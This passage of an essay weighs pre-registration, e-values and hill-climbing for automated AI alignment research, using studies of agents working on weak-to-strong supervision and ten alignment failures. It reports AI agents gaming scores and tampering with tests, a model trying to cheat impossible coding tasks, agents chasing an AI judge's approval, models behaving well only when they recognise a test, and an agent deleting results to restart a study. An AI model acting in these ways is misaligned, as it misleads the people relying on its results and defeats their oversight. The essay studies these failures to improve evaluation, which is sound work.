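If the agent tampers in 10 of the first 100 runs, the e-value is

0.5¹⁰ × 1.125⁹⁰ ≈ 39,

which is above 20, so the team can reject the old rate of 20%. If it had tampered in 20 of the 100 runs, the e-value would be about 0.01. The team could also have stopped earlier, since 26 clean runs in a row would have been enough.

If the training did nothing, the e-value would reach 20 at some point in the first 100 runs about 3.4% of the time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses why the error rate is below the permitted 5% when a study has a time limit. The threshold is set to keep the error rate within 5% even if researchers keep checking the results indefinitely, so it is stricter than necessary for a study that ends.

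This strictness makes real effects harder to detect. If the number of runs is fixed in advance at 83, a conventional one-sided test has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10%. The e-value has only about a 65% chance of reaching 20 within 83 runs, although the team can add more runs if it doesn't.

The test also depends on which alternative the team bets on. If the team bets on 10% but the training cuts tampering only to 15%, fewer than half of studies will reach 20 within 200 runs. The example treats the old rate as known exactly, but a team that reruns the old version, as the finished plan requires, needs an e-value for comparing two uncertain rates. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019), a founding paper on the subject, includes this case among its examples.

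E-values don't prevent an agent from starting over. The 1-in-20 guarantee applies to a single continuous game. An agent that abandons a study when the e-value drops, deletes the results and begins again with $1 has up to a 64% chance of a false positive over 20 attempts, so the team still needs a log that the agent can't edit.

### Agents that test each other's hypotheses

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that gives AI agents this kind of test. It takes a broad claim, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a molecule that immune cells use as a signal). One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the claim, and a second analyses data to test it and reports a p-value. A formula converts the p-value into an e-value. The published example matches

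e = 1 / (2√p),

so p = 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. The system multiplies the e-values from successive tests and accepts the claim once the product reaches 10, which corresponds to an error rate of 10%.

For ZAP70, the first test found nothing (p = 1.0), which left the e-value at 0.5. The second tested whether the gene's activity rises and falls with that of related genes. It gave p = 0.0088 and raised the combined e-value to 2.67. The third attempt failed to produce a p-value. A test of rare mutations then gave p = 0.00047, which brought the combined e-value to 30.78, above the threshold.

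Converting a p-value to an e-value works for any valid test the agent chooses, but it loses some of the evidence. In the tampering example, 10 cases in 100 give a p-value of about 0.006, which converts to an e-value of only 6.6. Calculating the e-value directly gave 39.

The agent that designs the tests sees the names of the data columns but not the data, so it can't choose a test based on a result it has already seen. Another model rejects tests that don't bear on the claim. Huang and colleagues scrambled the data so that no claim was true and counted how often the system accepted one anyway.

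| Version of the system | Claims from six academic fields | Claims about interleukin-2 | Claims about interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| With Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

The full system stayed close to the permitted 10% and accepted 58% to 64% of the true claims. Nine human experts did about as well on the interleukin-2 claims but took almost ten times as long.

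The mathematical guarantee holds only if each test follows from the claim and each p-value is correct, and the mathematics doesn't ensure either condition. Without the relevance checker, the false-positive rate for the two immune molecules more than tripled with the same formula. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, the full system accepted 78% of the false claims about interleukin-2. Huang and colleagues found that the most common causes of the system's failures were misinterpreted p-values (36%) and badly designed tests (28%). All their models are old now, and better ones should make fewer of these mistakes, but a team would still need to check.

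Researchers have started to use e-values to test AI systems themselves. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets an auditor choose test cases freely and stop at any time, which suits someone who is looking for failures and wants to follow up each one. POPPER tests one claim at a time, but an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour may report dozens of findings. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) addresses the problem of how many of those findings are false.

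### Separate people for the plan, the work and the check

None of these methods stops an agent from writing a conclusion that ignores the plan, as Claude Code did in some of the immigration analyses. An obvious solution is to have one party write the plan, another carry it out, and a third compare the plan with the report.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of agents that have to register plans. It uses 39 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tried to replicate with new data. Twenty had met the human team's registered criteria for success and 19 had not. An agent reads the original paper, then fills in a 30-field plan covering the hypothesis, data, method and analysis steps. It runs the analysis, compares what it did with what it planned, and decides whether the finding replicated. Another language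 model grades the agent's work against the human team's documents.

| Model running the agent | Plan score, graded by GPT-4o | Plan score, graded by GPT-5 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.8 | 54.2 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.4 | 54.0 | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 48.8 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.2 | 42.7 | 48.7% |

GPT-5-mini did no better than always answering "replicated", which would have been right 51% of the time. GPT-5's lead over o3 is only four verdicts out of 39 findings. These models are also old.

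Writing a good plan and reaching the right verdict were fairly separate skills. When Nguyen and colleagues withheld the human team's code, GPT-5 explored the data more and wrote better plans, but its verdicts matched the human team's less often. They also report that departures from the registered plan and small differences in the code could lead agents to the wrong verdict even when everything ran without errors.

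In one case, an agent translated a script into another programming language and forgot to load the data. When the script crashed, the agent fixed it by loading a file called "data_clean" instead of "data_clean_5pct". Both files existed, so the script ran without an error, but it produced the wrong answer. Comparing the script with a plan that named the exact file would have revealed the mistake.

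The benchmark also shows how hard it is to automate the third role. Switching the grader from GPT-4o to GPT-5 lowered every plan score by more than 25 points, although the models' ranking stayed the same. On a sample of 128 graded items, the two graders' scores correlated at only 0.40. Human graders agreed only moderately with one another, so part of the difficulty is in the grading task itself. One model's score of 80 out of 100 for following the plan is therefore not enough reason for a developer to accept or reject an agent's work.

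Many of the comparisons don't need a model's judgement, though. In the tampering experiment, the engineer and a colleague could write the plan, store it where the research agent can read it but not change it, and keep the forecasts in a separate file. After the agent finishes, a script could confirm that the model versions, prompts and number of runs match the plan, and apply the decision rule to the numbers. A person would then read the log of deviations and check that the written conclusion agrees with the verdict. If a second AI model helps with this, it should preferably come from another company, since two copies of the same model may overlook the same mistakes.

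### The missing comparison

ReplicatorBench can't show whether registering a plan helped, because every agent had to register one. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) announces a follow-up on whether agents choose consistently and openly among equally justifiable analyses. This follow-up is closer to the problem of p-hacking, but the announcement doesn't mention a comparison group of agents without plans.

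No published study seems to have compared identical agents with and without a requirement to register a plan. Vaccaro argues for pre-registration partly by analogy with research on people, but in psychology, plain pre-registration barely changed the share of positive results. The evidence on agents comes from tests of individual safeguards. Thomas and colleagues showed that a commitment to the next model removes most of the benefit of searching, and Huang and colleagues showed that a relevance checker prevents many false positives. Neither result shows what would happen if a developer only told an agent to write a plan first.

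The experiment would be fairly easy to run. A team could give an agent data with no real effect, require a registered plan in a random half of the runs, and count how often the agent reports a finding. If requiring a plan cut false findings from 20% to 10%, about 200 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the same calculation as in the tampering example. The team would also need some data sets with a real effect, because otherwise an agent that never reported a finding would get a perfect score.

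## Does the format suit automated alignment research as it is done now?

Researchers who automate alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) rarely ask their agents to test a hypothesis. They give the agents a score and tell them to raise it, an approach known as hill-climbing. Shin's economic-forecasting agent worked this way, and *EurekAgent* (2026) describes a general system for it. Its agents receive a description of the problem, a budget and feedback from a hidden scoring program. They "freely decide their own research strategies", and nobody tells them what a failure would mean.

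Two Anthropic studies from 2026 provide the best evidence of how well this works on safety problems.

### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers imitate this problem by having a weak model label the training data for a stronger one, which might copy its teacher's mistakes or might outgrow them. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

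score = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

For example, suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the student would get 80% after training on correct labels. If the student gets 75% after training on the teacher's labels, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

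The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set. They therefore tried the two best methods on other kinds of data, allowing changes only to the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

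The team also tried a method in Anthropic's own training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. The improvement was half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues suspect a problem with the trial, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements. The two accounts differ on which method was tried. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective one, but the technical post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, a discrepancy that a one-page plan naming the method would have settled.

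Anthropic warns against overinterpreting the success because it had picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation". Most alignment problems have no single metric to improve.

### Ten alignment failures

The broader August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards). For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt could use one processor for about 30 minutes. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

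A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed, so a rise from 50% to 80% counted as 60%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, which forced them to improve on every benchmark. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%.

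| Test | What Chen and colleagues used it for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks, with the questions hidden from the agents | Ranking the methods | The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap |
| Three tests of general ability | Disqualifying methods that did clear damage | Every reported method passed |
| One further benchmark, kept secret from the agents | Choosing among the leading methods | The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten failures |
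| Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, holds a conversation of up to five turns with the trained model, and scores its worst behaviour | Final test | Better than the untrained model in almost every comparison |
| A larger model | Final test | The improvement carried over |

For deception, the agents had worked on Gemma-2-2B, and the larger model was Gemma-2-9B, which has 4.5 times as many parameters. Across the ten failures, this ratio ranged from 1.8 to 4.7.

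The deception result was more modest in the audits than on the benchmarks. On the benchmarks, the winning method closed 82% of the gap. In three-turn Petri audits, where 1 is the best score and 10 the worst, it lowered the model's score from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way to 1. A method from the middle of the ranking did just as well. The benchmark gains on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) carried over well to the audits, where the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1.

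The claim about general ability is also weaker than it sounds. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method only if its confidence interval on one of the three tests lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this rule would miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The engineer in the tampering example made the same mistake of treating "no significant difference" as "no difference". Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), more cautiously describes the methods as "largely preserving" general ability.

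In both studies, some agents tried to game the score. The researchers disqualified the attempts they caught, which were 2.4% of the methods in August.

### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic's summary, on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%.

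That compares the best of about 150 attempts in each run with the average of six single attempts. The agents' best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human idea. The human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that picking the highest of 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result, and that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, so their early ideas were usually no better.

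The agents were cheaper than the researchers, at about $4 an hour each for the use of Claude compared with $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the processors. A researcher's time on one idea cost $1,200 if it took the full eight hours.

### Runs that people struggle to read

Somebody still has to work out what the agents did. The August 2026 LessWrong post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three hill-climbing runs by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. One thought a run had gone well although several agents had drifted from the task, and another dismissed a run that contained some useful work.

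The team repeated two of the tasks, and the new runs went much like the old ones. In one task, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, decided that the score had become useless, made up harder tests for themselves, and solved the problem the researchers cared about. They did the same in the repeat run, with similar strategies. The team considers this its most successful task by far, although it had set the score too low by accident.

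In the other, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions are shaping those of AI safety researchers. They soon stopped looking for new evidence and focused on raising the score that an AI judge gave them. The team tried again with a different Claude model, more time and no interruptions, but the agents failed in the same way. In both runs, they chose the same unusual statistic as their main evidence.

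When two runs of the same agents agree, the agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the second run may repeat the first one's mistakes. In Chen's study, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy relied on the same published technique. A team that wants an independent check should change the test or the people involved rather than run the same agents again.

The blog-post task also shows why a pre-registered plan should fix the question but leave the answer open. The team told the agents to argue for a conclusion it had chosen in advance, and it suspects that this encouraged them to misbehave.

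### What each format rewards

Hill-climbing keeps whatever raises the score, so the result depends heavily on which score people choose. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two related ones. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that its agent never questioned the measure it was trying to raise, even when it could see several others and explanations of why each mattered. One of the paper's systems got its best result after a person changed the kind of data it used.

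A well-designed score can include rules set in advance. In a week-long run on a larger model, Chen's agents worked on ten failures at once. Chen and colleagues had set a limit on refusals beforehand, because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. They rejected the highest-scoring submission, which reached 48, because it had made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best permitted submission scored 22. Without the rule, someone would have had to decide whether to give up more than half of the apparent progress.

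The two formats differ most in how much a null result, meaning one that shows no effect, can establish. In hill-climbing, a failed attempt is a low entry on a leaderboard. It may keep other agents from repeating the idea, but it is weak evidence about whether the idea works. Suppose a method helps on every benchmark, but on one of them it raises the model's true rate only from 50% to 53%. With 200 questions, the measured rate will be at or below 50% by chance about one time in five, and the method's overall score, a geometric mean, will then be zero. A null result from a large enough registered experiment, as in the tampering example, can rule out an improvement worth having.

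| | Raising a score | Testing a registered hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What it rewards | The highest number | A clear answer, whichever way it comes out |
| Value of a null result | Low: one short attempt that scored badly | High, if the sample is large enough to rule out a useful effect |
| How people check the output | Hidden tests, audits and a monitor that reads the code | Comparing the report with the plan and applying the decision rule |
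| Main cost | Computing, spread over many small attempts | A person's time to write the plan, and a large sample for each claim |
| What it depends on most | A score that reflects the real goal | A question worth asking and a threshold that somebody will act on |

The August study already included an element of pre-registration. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper, without results, describing its method, the reasons for it and the data. Software then locked the text so the agent couldn't rewrite its reasons to suit the result, and a second AI model checked that the code matched the description. But the papers didn't commit anyone to a numerical prediction or a decision.

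### One claim, rewritten

To see what full registration would add, take the claim that the deception method works on a model 4.5 times larger. Suppose a developer would pay for a trial on its own production model only if the result showed an improvement of at least 10 percentage points. These figures are invented.

| Part of the plan | What the August study already had | What registration would add |
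|---|---|---|
| Method | Code and description fixed before training | Nothing |
| Claim | The improvement carries over to a larger model | It raises the share of honest answers by at least 10 points |
| Larger model | Gemma-2-9B, which played no part in the search | A dated record of the choice |
| Baseline | The untrained model | The best human idea as well, trained on the same larger model |
| Test data | A benchmark hidden from the agents, though it helped to choose the method | 400 new scenarios, written after the choice |
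| Rival explanations | Tests of general ability during the search | A limit on refusals of harmless requests; five separate trainings, in case one was lucky |
| Decision rule | None | Run the trial if the estimate is at least 10 points and the interval excludes zero; drop the method if the whole interval is below 10 points; otherwise record the result as inconclusive |

If the method has no effect and the untrained model answers honestly half the time, testing each version on 400 scenarios gives about an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point improvement. If the true improvement is 15 points, the developer will go ahead about 93% of the time. Both figures ignore variation between training runs. If that variation is typically about 4 points, using a single run adds roughly 8 points of uncertainty in either direction, which more scenarios can't reduce. Using five runs reduces it to about 3.5 points.

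The hidden tests had already prevented much of the potential p-hacking. The agents couldn't tune their method to data they never saw, and nobody selected it for its performance on the larger model. A dated list of the larger models the researchers meant to use would still help, because in four of the ten cases they switched to a different model family. They may have had good practical reasons for this, but the list would rule out that anyone chose the pairs after seeing how they performed.

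Most of what registration adds concerns the decision. "Better than the untrained model" is a low bar for a developer that already has other ways to reduce deception, and without a minimum effect size, a tiny improvement would count as success.

### Why not register everything?

The April study provides the best argument against the format. During development, Wen and colleagues tried giving agents a fixed sequence of steps, such as proposing ideas, making a plan and writing the code, and the agents did worse than without one. Without a set sequence, they often ran a quick, small experiment first to test an idea's main assumption. The team also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which led to much worse results. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but didn't work, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing time that they would otherwise have redirected. Wen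 and colleagues caution that they didn't test these lessons at full scale.

Plans also go out of date quickly. The August study's ten main searches each lasted at most two days, and on average the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the search. On two of the failures, the agents switched to a different type of training around the midpoint because it worked better.

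Pre-registration would also add paperwork. If a person spent only ten minutes reviewing a plan for each of the 1,601 methods, the reviews would take 267 hours and cost about $40,000 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. By comparison, the agents in the ten main searches would have cost at most $9,600, again excluding the cost of the processors.

But the freedom to abandon a plan helps only if the agent can tell when to do so. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had that freedom and used it to drop promising ideas after tests that were too small. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, had a score that arrived quickly and was reasonably informative. In the August study, agents that started from a human researcher's written idea did about as well as the others, but they were allowed to drop it after a fair try. The harm may come from committing to an idea rather than from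 writing it down.

### Explore first, then confirm

A sensible approach is to let agents search freely, then register a test of the few results that someone intends to act on. Van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed this for language research, and Thomas and colleagues' protocol for future models has the same structure.

Hill-climbing already comes close to pre-registration. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gives an agent eight processors and 12 hours to improve a scientific model by any method. The test data isn't on the agent's machine, and only the person running the study does the final evaluation, after the search ends. If there is no validation data, the agent must decide at the start how it will choose its final model. To make this evaluation a registered test, the person would only have to write down beforehand what result they expect and what they will do if they don't get it.

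The rules of the search are also worth registering, because they don't become outdated the way ideas do. They include the benchmarks, the limits on side effects, the budget, and how the team will choose a winner. Hofman and colleagues' two-form protocol works similarly.

A team should register only a small number of tests. If none of the 1,601 methods worked and a team tested each at the usual 5% threshold, about 80 would pass by chance. If the team tested only the ten winners, the chance of at least one false positive would be 40%, and the Bonferroni correction would bring it below 5%.

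Researchers should register their predictions when someone is about to spend a lot of money or rely on the result. In the April study, that point came before the trial on Claude Sonnet 4. In August, Chen and colleagues had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive after 60 hours, but it is the best of dozens of attempts, measured with the same kind of audit that guided the search. Before replacing any of its normal safety training based on this evidence, a developer should want a registered test on audits the agent had never used.

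### Which questions suit which format?

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates experiments, conceptual research, and direct work on making a particular system better aligned. Hill-climbing suits much of the direct work. For example, it suits the question "Which training method makes this model less sycophantic?" because several benchmarks exist, an attempt takes half an hour, and people don't much care why the winning method won, as long as it passes the hidden tests.

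Registered hypotheses suit questions where a negative result is as useful as a positive one, such as whether a filter works well enough for the developer to release a model, or whether a chatbot gives in because it loses track of its instructions or because it learned to please people. Leaderboards don't work for these questions because there is no score to raise. They also don't suit measuring how often a model does something dangerous, because the developer needs an accurate rate and an agent optimizing for a high safety score would favor a low one.

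Chen and colleagues identify two kinds of failure that would be hard to hill-climb. Some are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only after an agent has been working for days, so each attempt takes days instead of half an hour. A team that can make only ten attempts can't rely on the best of 150, and it has to think harder about what it could learn from each one. That favours registering hypotheses and forecasting which experiments are worth running.

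Neither format helps much in deciding what to measure. Cotton-Barratt groups benchmark design with conceptual research, though experimenters do most of it today and often find it the hardest part. An agent can raise a deception score or test a hypothesis about deception, but someone must first decide whether a chatbot that flatters its user is being deceptive. People may not notice an agent's mistakes on such questions, which is the main worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute.

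## What can still go wrong when the plan is followed?

A research agent can follow its plan exactly and still mislead the people who rely on its results. The plan fixes what the agent will measure, but that measure may be a poor choice.

### Measuring a stand-in

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, start from the point that an AI system's safety is harder to test directly than its capability. Researchers can train a coding model and give it problems to see whether it improved, but they can't give a very capable model the opportunity to turn on its users and watch what happens. Safety researchers therefore rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as a model's score on an honesty test or signals inside the model that seem to track lying.

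Someone then has to judge how much the proxy reveals about real behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear standard of success and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways. Their historical example is the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They had decades to correct their mistake, but a developer that releases a dangerous model because of a mistaken belief may not have the chance to correct it.

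The paper argues that agents' mistakes will be harder to catch than people's. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people tend to miss. Agents may also make errors that no human researcher would think to look for. The argument is mostly about future systems. The paper cites developers' figures for current ones, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but says many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

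A team can at least state in its plan the assumption that connects the proxy to the outcome it stands for, and what would refute that assumption. The tampering experiment uses made-up impossible tasks, so the team has to assume that if training reduces tampering on those tasks, it also reduces tampering on customers' tasks. The team could write this down and add that it will drop the assumption if the two versions of the coding agent tamper equally often on 300 impossible tasks from customers.

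Nobody can register an assumption they haven't noticed. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a study based on observing researchers as they ran a registered medical trial in the Netherlands. The researchers made some decisions without realising there was an alternative, so they couldn't have put those decisions in the plan.

### Ten studies that share one assumption

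Even if every study is correct, people can make mistakes when they combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). If all ten rely on the same theory of how language models adopt personas, one flaw in that theory undermines them all.

Suppose, as in the earlier release example, that a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its system is unsafe. The developer runs ten registered studies, and all ten give favourable results. Each study had an 80% chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it is unsafe, so each favourable result doubles the odds that the system is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance that the system is unsafe falls to 0.04%.

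Now suppose that all ten studies assume the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and that there is a 10% chance this is false. If it is false, an unsafe system does as well in the tests as a safe one. The chance that an unsafe system gets ten favourable results is then

0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0108,

compared with 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, for a safe system. The odds rise by a factor of only 9.9, and there is still a 4.1% chance that the system is unsafe, about 100 times the first figure.

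| Favourable studies | Chance that the system is unsafe, if the studies are independent | The same chance, if they share an assumption that is 10% likely to be false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 19% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 0.00004% | 4.1% |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind barely raise the odds. The odds can never rise by more than a factor of 10, which is 1 divided by the chance that the assumption is false.

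This can reverse a decision. If releasing an unsafe system loses 400 and releasing a safe one gains 10, release is worthwhile only when the chance that the system is unsafe is below 2.4%. A developer that treated the ten studies as independent would release the system, at an average loss of 7. It would do better to test the independence assumption first. Suppose the test always confirms the assumption when it is true and exposes it 91% of the time when it is false. Passing would then cut the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%. With the same ten studies, the chance that the system is unsafe would be 0.5%, low enough to justify release.

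Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled a similar problem with police line-ups. In the model, a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. But 1% of line-ups are biased, and in those, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he did it. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of his guilt to 95%. Beyond a certain point, each extra witness who picks him weakens the case, because witnesses often fail to recognise a guilty person and a long unbroken run of identifications therefore suggests a biased line-up. A safety team should be similarly suspicious when a model passes every test, if a safe but imperfect model would sometimes fail some of them.

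If every plan lists its main assumptions in a standard form, a developer can count how many of its favourable studies depend on each one. That would have exposed the problem in the example, though somebody would still have had to estimate the 10%. Other connections between studies are harder to list. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents with the same training may share blind spots, and so may the people who review their work. They consider having an agent choose a few key studies so that there are fewer to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice.

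### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" where the tested model can read it. They also cite evidence that models can detect who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a reviewer who changed the file name might miss other signs of a test.

Suppose the retrained coding agent recognises 60% of the made-up tasks as tests and never tampers with those. It tampers with 20% of the rest, the same rate as before retraining. The measured tampering rate will be about 8%, and the team will adopt the training under its decision rule, although customers would see no improvement.

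Mixing in real customers' tasks would help here too, and the plan could state how large a gap between these and the test tasks would invalidate the result. But if the agent can tell that it is being tested on the customers' tasks too, there may be no gap.

### Training agents to predict results

If people judge proxies badly, perhaps agents could learn to judge them better. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training agents to predict the results of alignment experiments, where the correct answers are available. An agent that can predict how models will do on honesty tests may have learned what makes models honest. It might then design better tests, or predict whether a model will scheme once it is in use. Registered experiments would be good training material, because a complete registry includes failures.

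One weakness remains, because the agent learns to predict test results. If models can pass an honesty test by sounding frank, the agent will learn which models sound frank. Checking whether it can also predict which models are honest requires a way to measure honesty, which is the original problem. The paper suggests experimenting with finished research projects that are too recent to be in the agent's training data, since researchers already know how those turned out.

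### Choosing a design or hypothesis that will succeed

Maziarz argues that researchers can still game the choice of what to register, even when the plan leaves nothing open. Journals favor results that differ from those already published, and results often depend on small details of the design. A researcher can therefore choose a design that is likely to produce a new result, register it and follow it exactly. He calls this "pre-hacking". The resulting literature is full of contradictions, even though each study is sound by itself.

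His examples come from drug trials. A company can compare its drug with a sugar pill rather than with a placebo that mimics the drug's side effects. Patients may respond more strongly to the mimic, which would make the drug look less impressive. A company can also enrol only the patients most likely to benefit, and he cites trials of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab that selected patients by a biological marker. That example seems a little unfair, because testing a drug on the patients it should help is good medicine, provided the company claims a benefit only for them.

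Maziarz writes about academic teams competing for novelty. A research agent inside a company may have the opposite incentive. If its developer rewards it for predictions that come true, it will do best by testing claims that everybody already knows are true.

Forecasts can expose this. Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, explains a measure of how severe a test is that the philosopher Karl Popper proposed:

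severity = P(result, given the hypothesis and background knowledge) / P(result, given background knowledge alone)

Popper wanted the predicted result to have a probability well below one half on background knowledge alone. Forecasts from people with no stake in the hypothesis give a rough estimate of that probability. If they put it at 97%, the hypothesis can make the result at most 1 / 0.97, or 1.03, times as probable, so a successful prediction is almost no evidence for the hypothesis. At the 15% that the sceptical colleague gave in the tampering experiment, the hypothesis could make the result up to 6.7 times as probable. Forecasters can all be wrong, though, as METR's trial of coding tools showed.

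A proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem, because it rewards honest forecasts but doesn't discourage easy questions. With the squared penalty from the earlier section, an honest agent expects to lose 0.24 on a hypothesis it considers 60% likely and only 0.03 on one it considers 97% likely, so it should choose the second if it can. The developer could instead reward the agent for how much its forecasts improve on its colleagues' average, which would leave it little to gain from questions on which everyone agrees.

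The developer could expose a favourable design by asking colleagues for two forecasts, one for the registered design and one for the design they would have chosen themselves, though nobody seems to have tried this. If they give the new training a 90% chance of success under the first design and 40% under the second, somebody should ask why the agent chose the first.

Decision rules are a less reliable way to catch trivial hypotheses. A team will find it awkward to write down what it will do if an obvious prediction fails, because nobody has considered that outcome, and this awkwardness is a useful warning. But an agent can easily attach a trivial decision to a trivial hypothesis, so whoever would have to act on the result should confirm that the decision is real.

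### Weak theories

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, object that pre-registration doesn't improve a poor theory. They argue that how much a statistical test can reveal depends on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and registering the test doesn't improve the match. They also see little reason to expect that filling in a form will help researchers think of better theories. A preprint of the paper, titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best", gives the example of a researcher who predicts an outcome at random and happens to be right, where registering the guess wouldn't make anyone trust the researcher's next one.

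Some reformers have conceded much of this. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020) says that psychologists discovered how little they could specify when preregistration forms became stricter. Researchers who must state the size of the effect they expect often don't know it, so they enter a conventional "medium" value. Their concepts can also be vague. Cognitive psychologists used "priming" for effects that last seconds, and social psychologists borrowed the word for effects that supposedly last months.

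The word "deception" could cause similar trouble in AI safety if one team uses it to mean flattery and another uses it to mean hiding a failed test. Scheel and colleagues recommend more descriptive work before anyone tests a hypothesis. This work includes defining concepts, checking measures and finding out when an effect occurs. For example, a developer could have a research agent collect and sort 500 cases of tampering before asking it to test a fix.

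The blog post *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”* replies to the preprint sentence by sentence. Its author agrees with ten of the critics' points, including that registration doesn't compensate for weak theory, but thinks they have missed the purpose of registration, which is to stop researchers from biasing results towards their favourite ideas. A theory that dictated every choice in the analysis would make registration unnecessary, but the author challenges the critics to name one in psychology. Even astrophysicists, whose theories are much stronger, sometimes hide the data from the people analysing it.

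The psychologist Daniël Lakens (2019) defends pre-registration differently, arguing that a registered plan lets readers judge how severe a test was, in Deborah Mayo's sense of how likely it was to expose a false claim. He compares a prediction to a dart throw, which is impressive if the thrower hits the bullseye after promising to, but not if they promised only to hit the board. Researchers should therefore also register which results would count against their hypothesis. In the tampering experiment, predicting that "the rate will fall by 8 to 12 points" makes for a much more severe test than predicting that "the rate will change", because many more results would contradict it.

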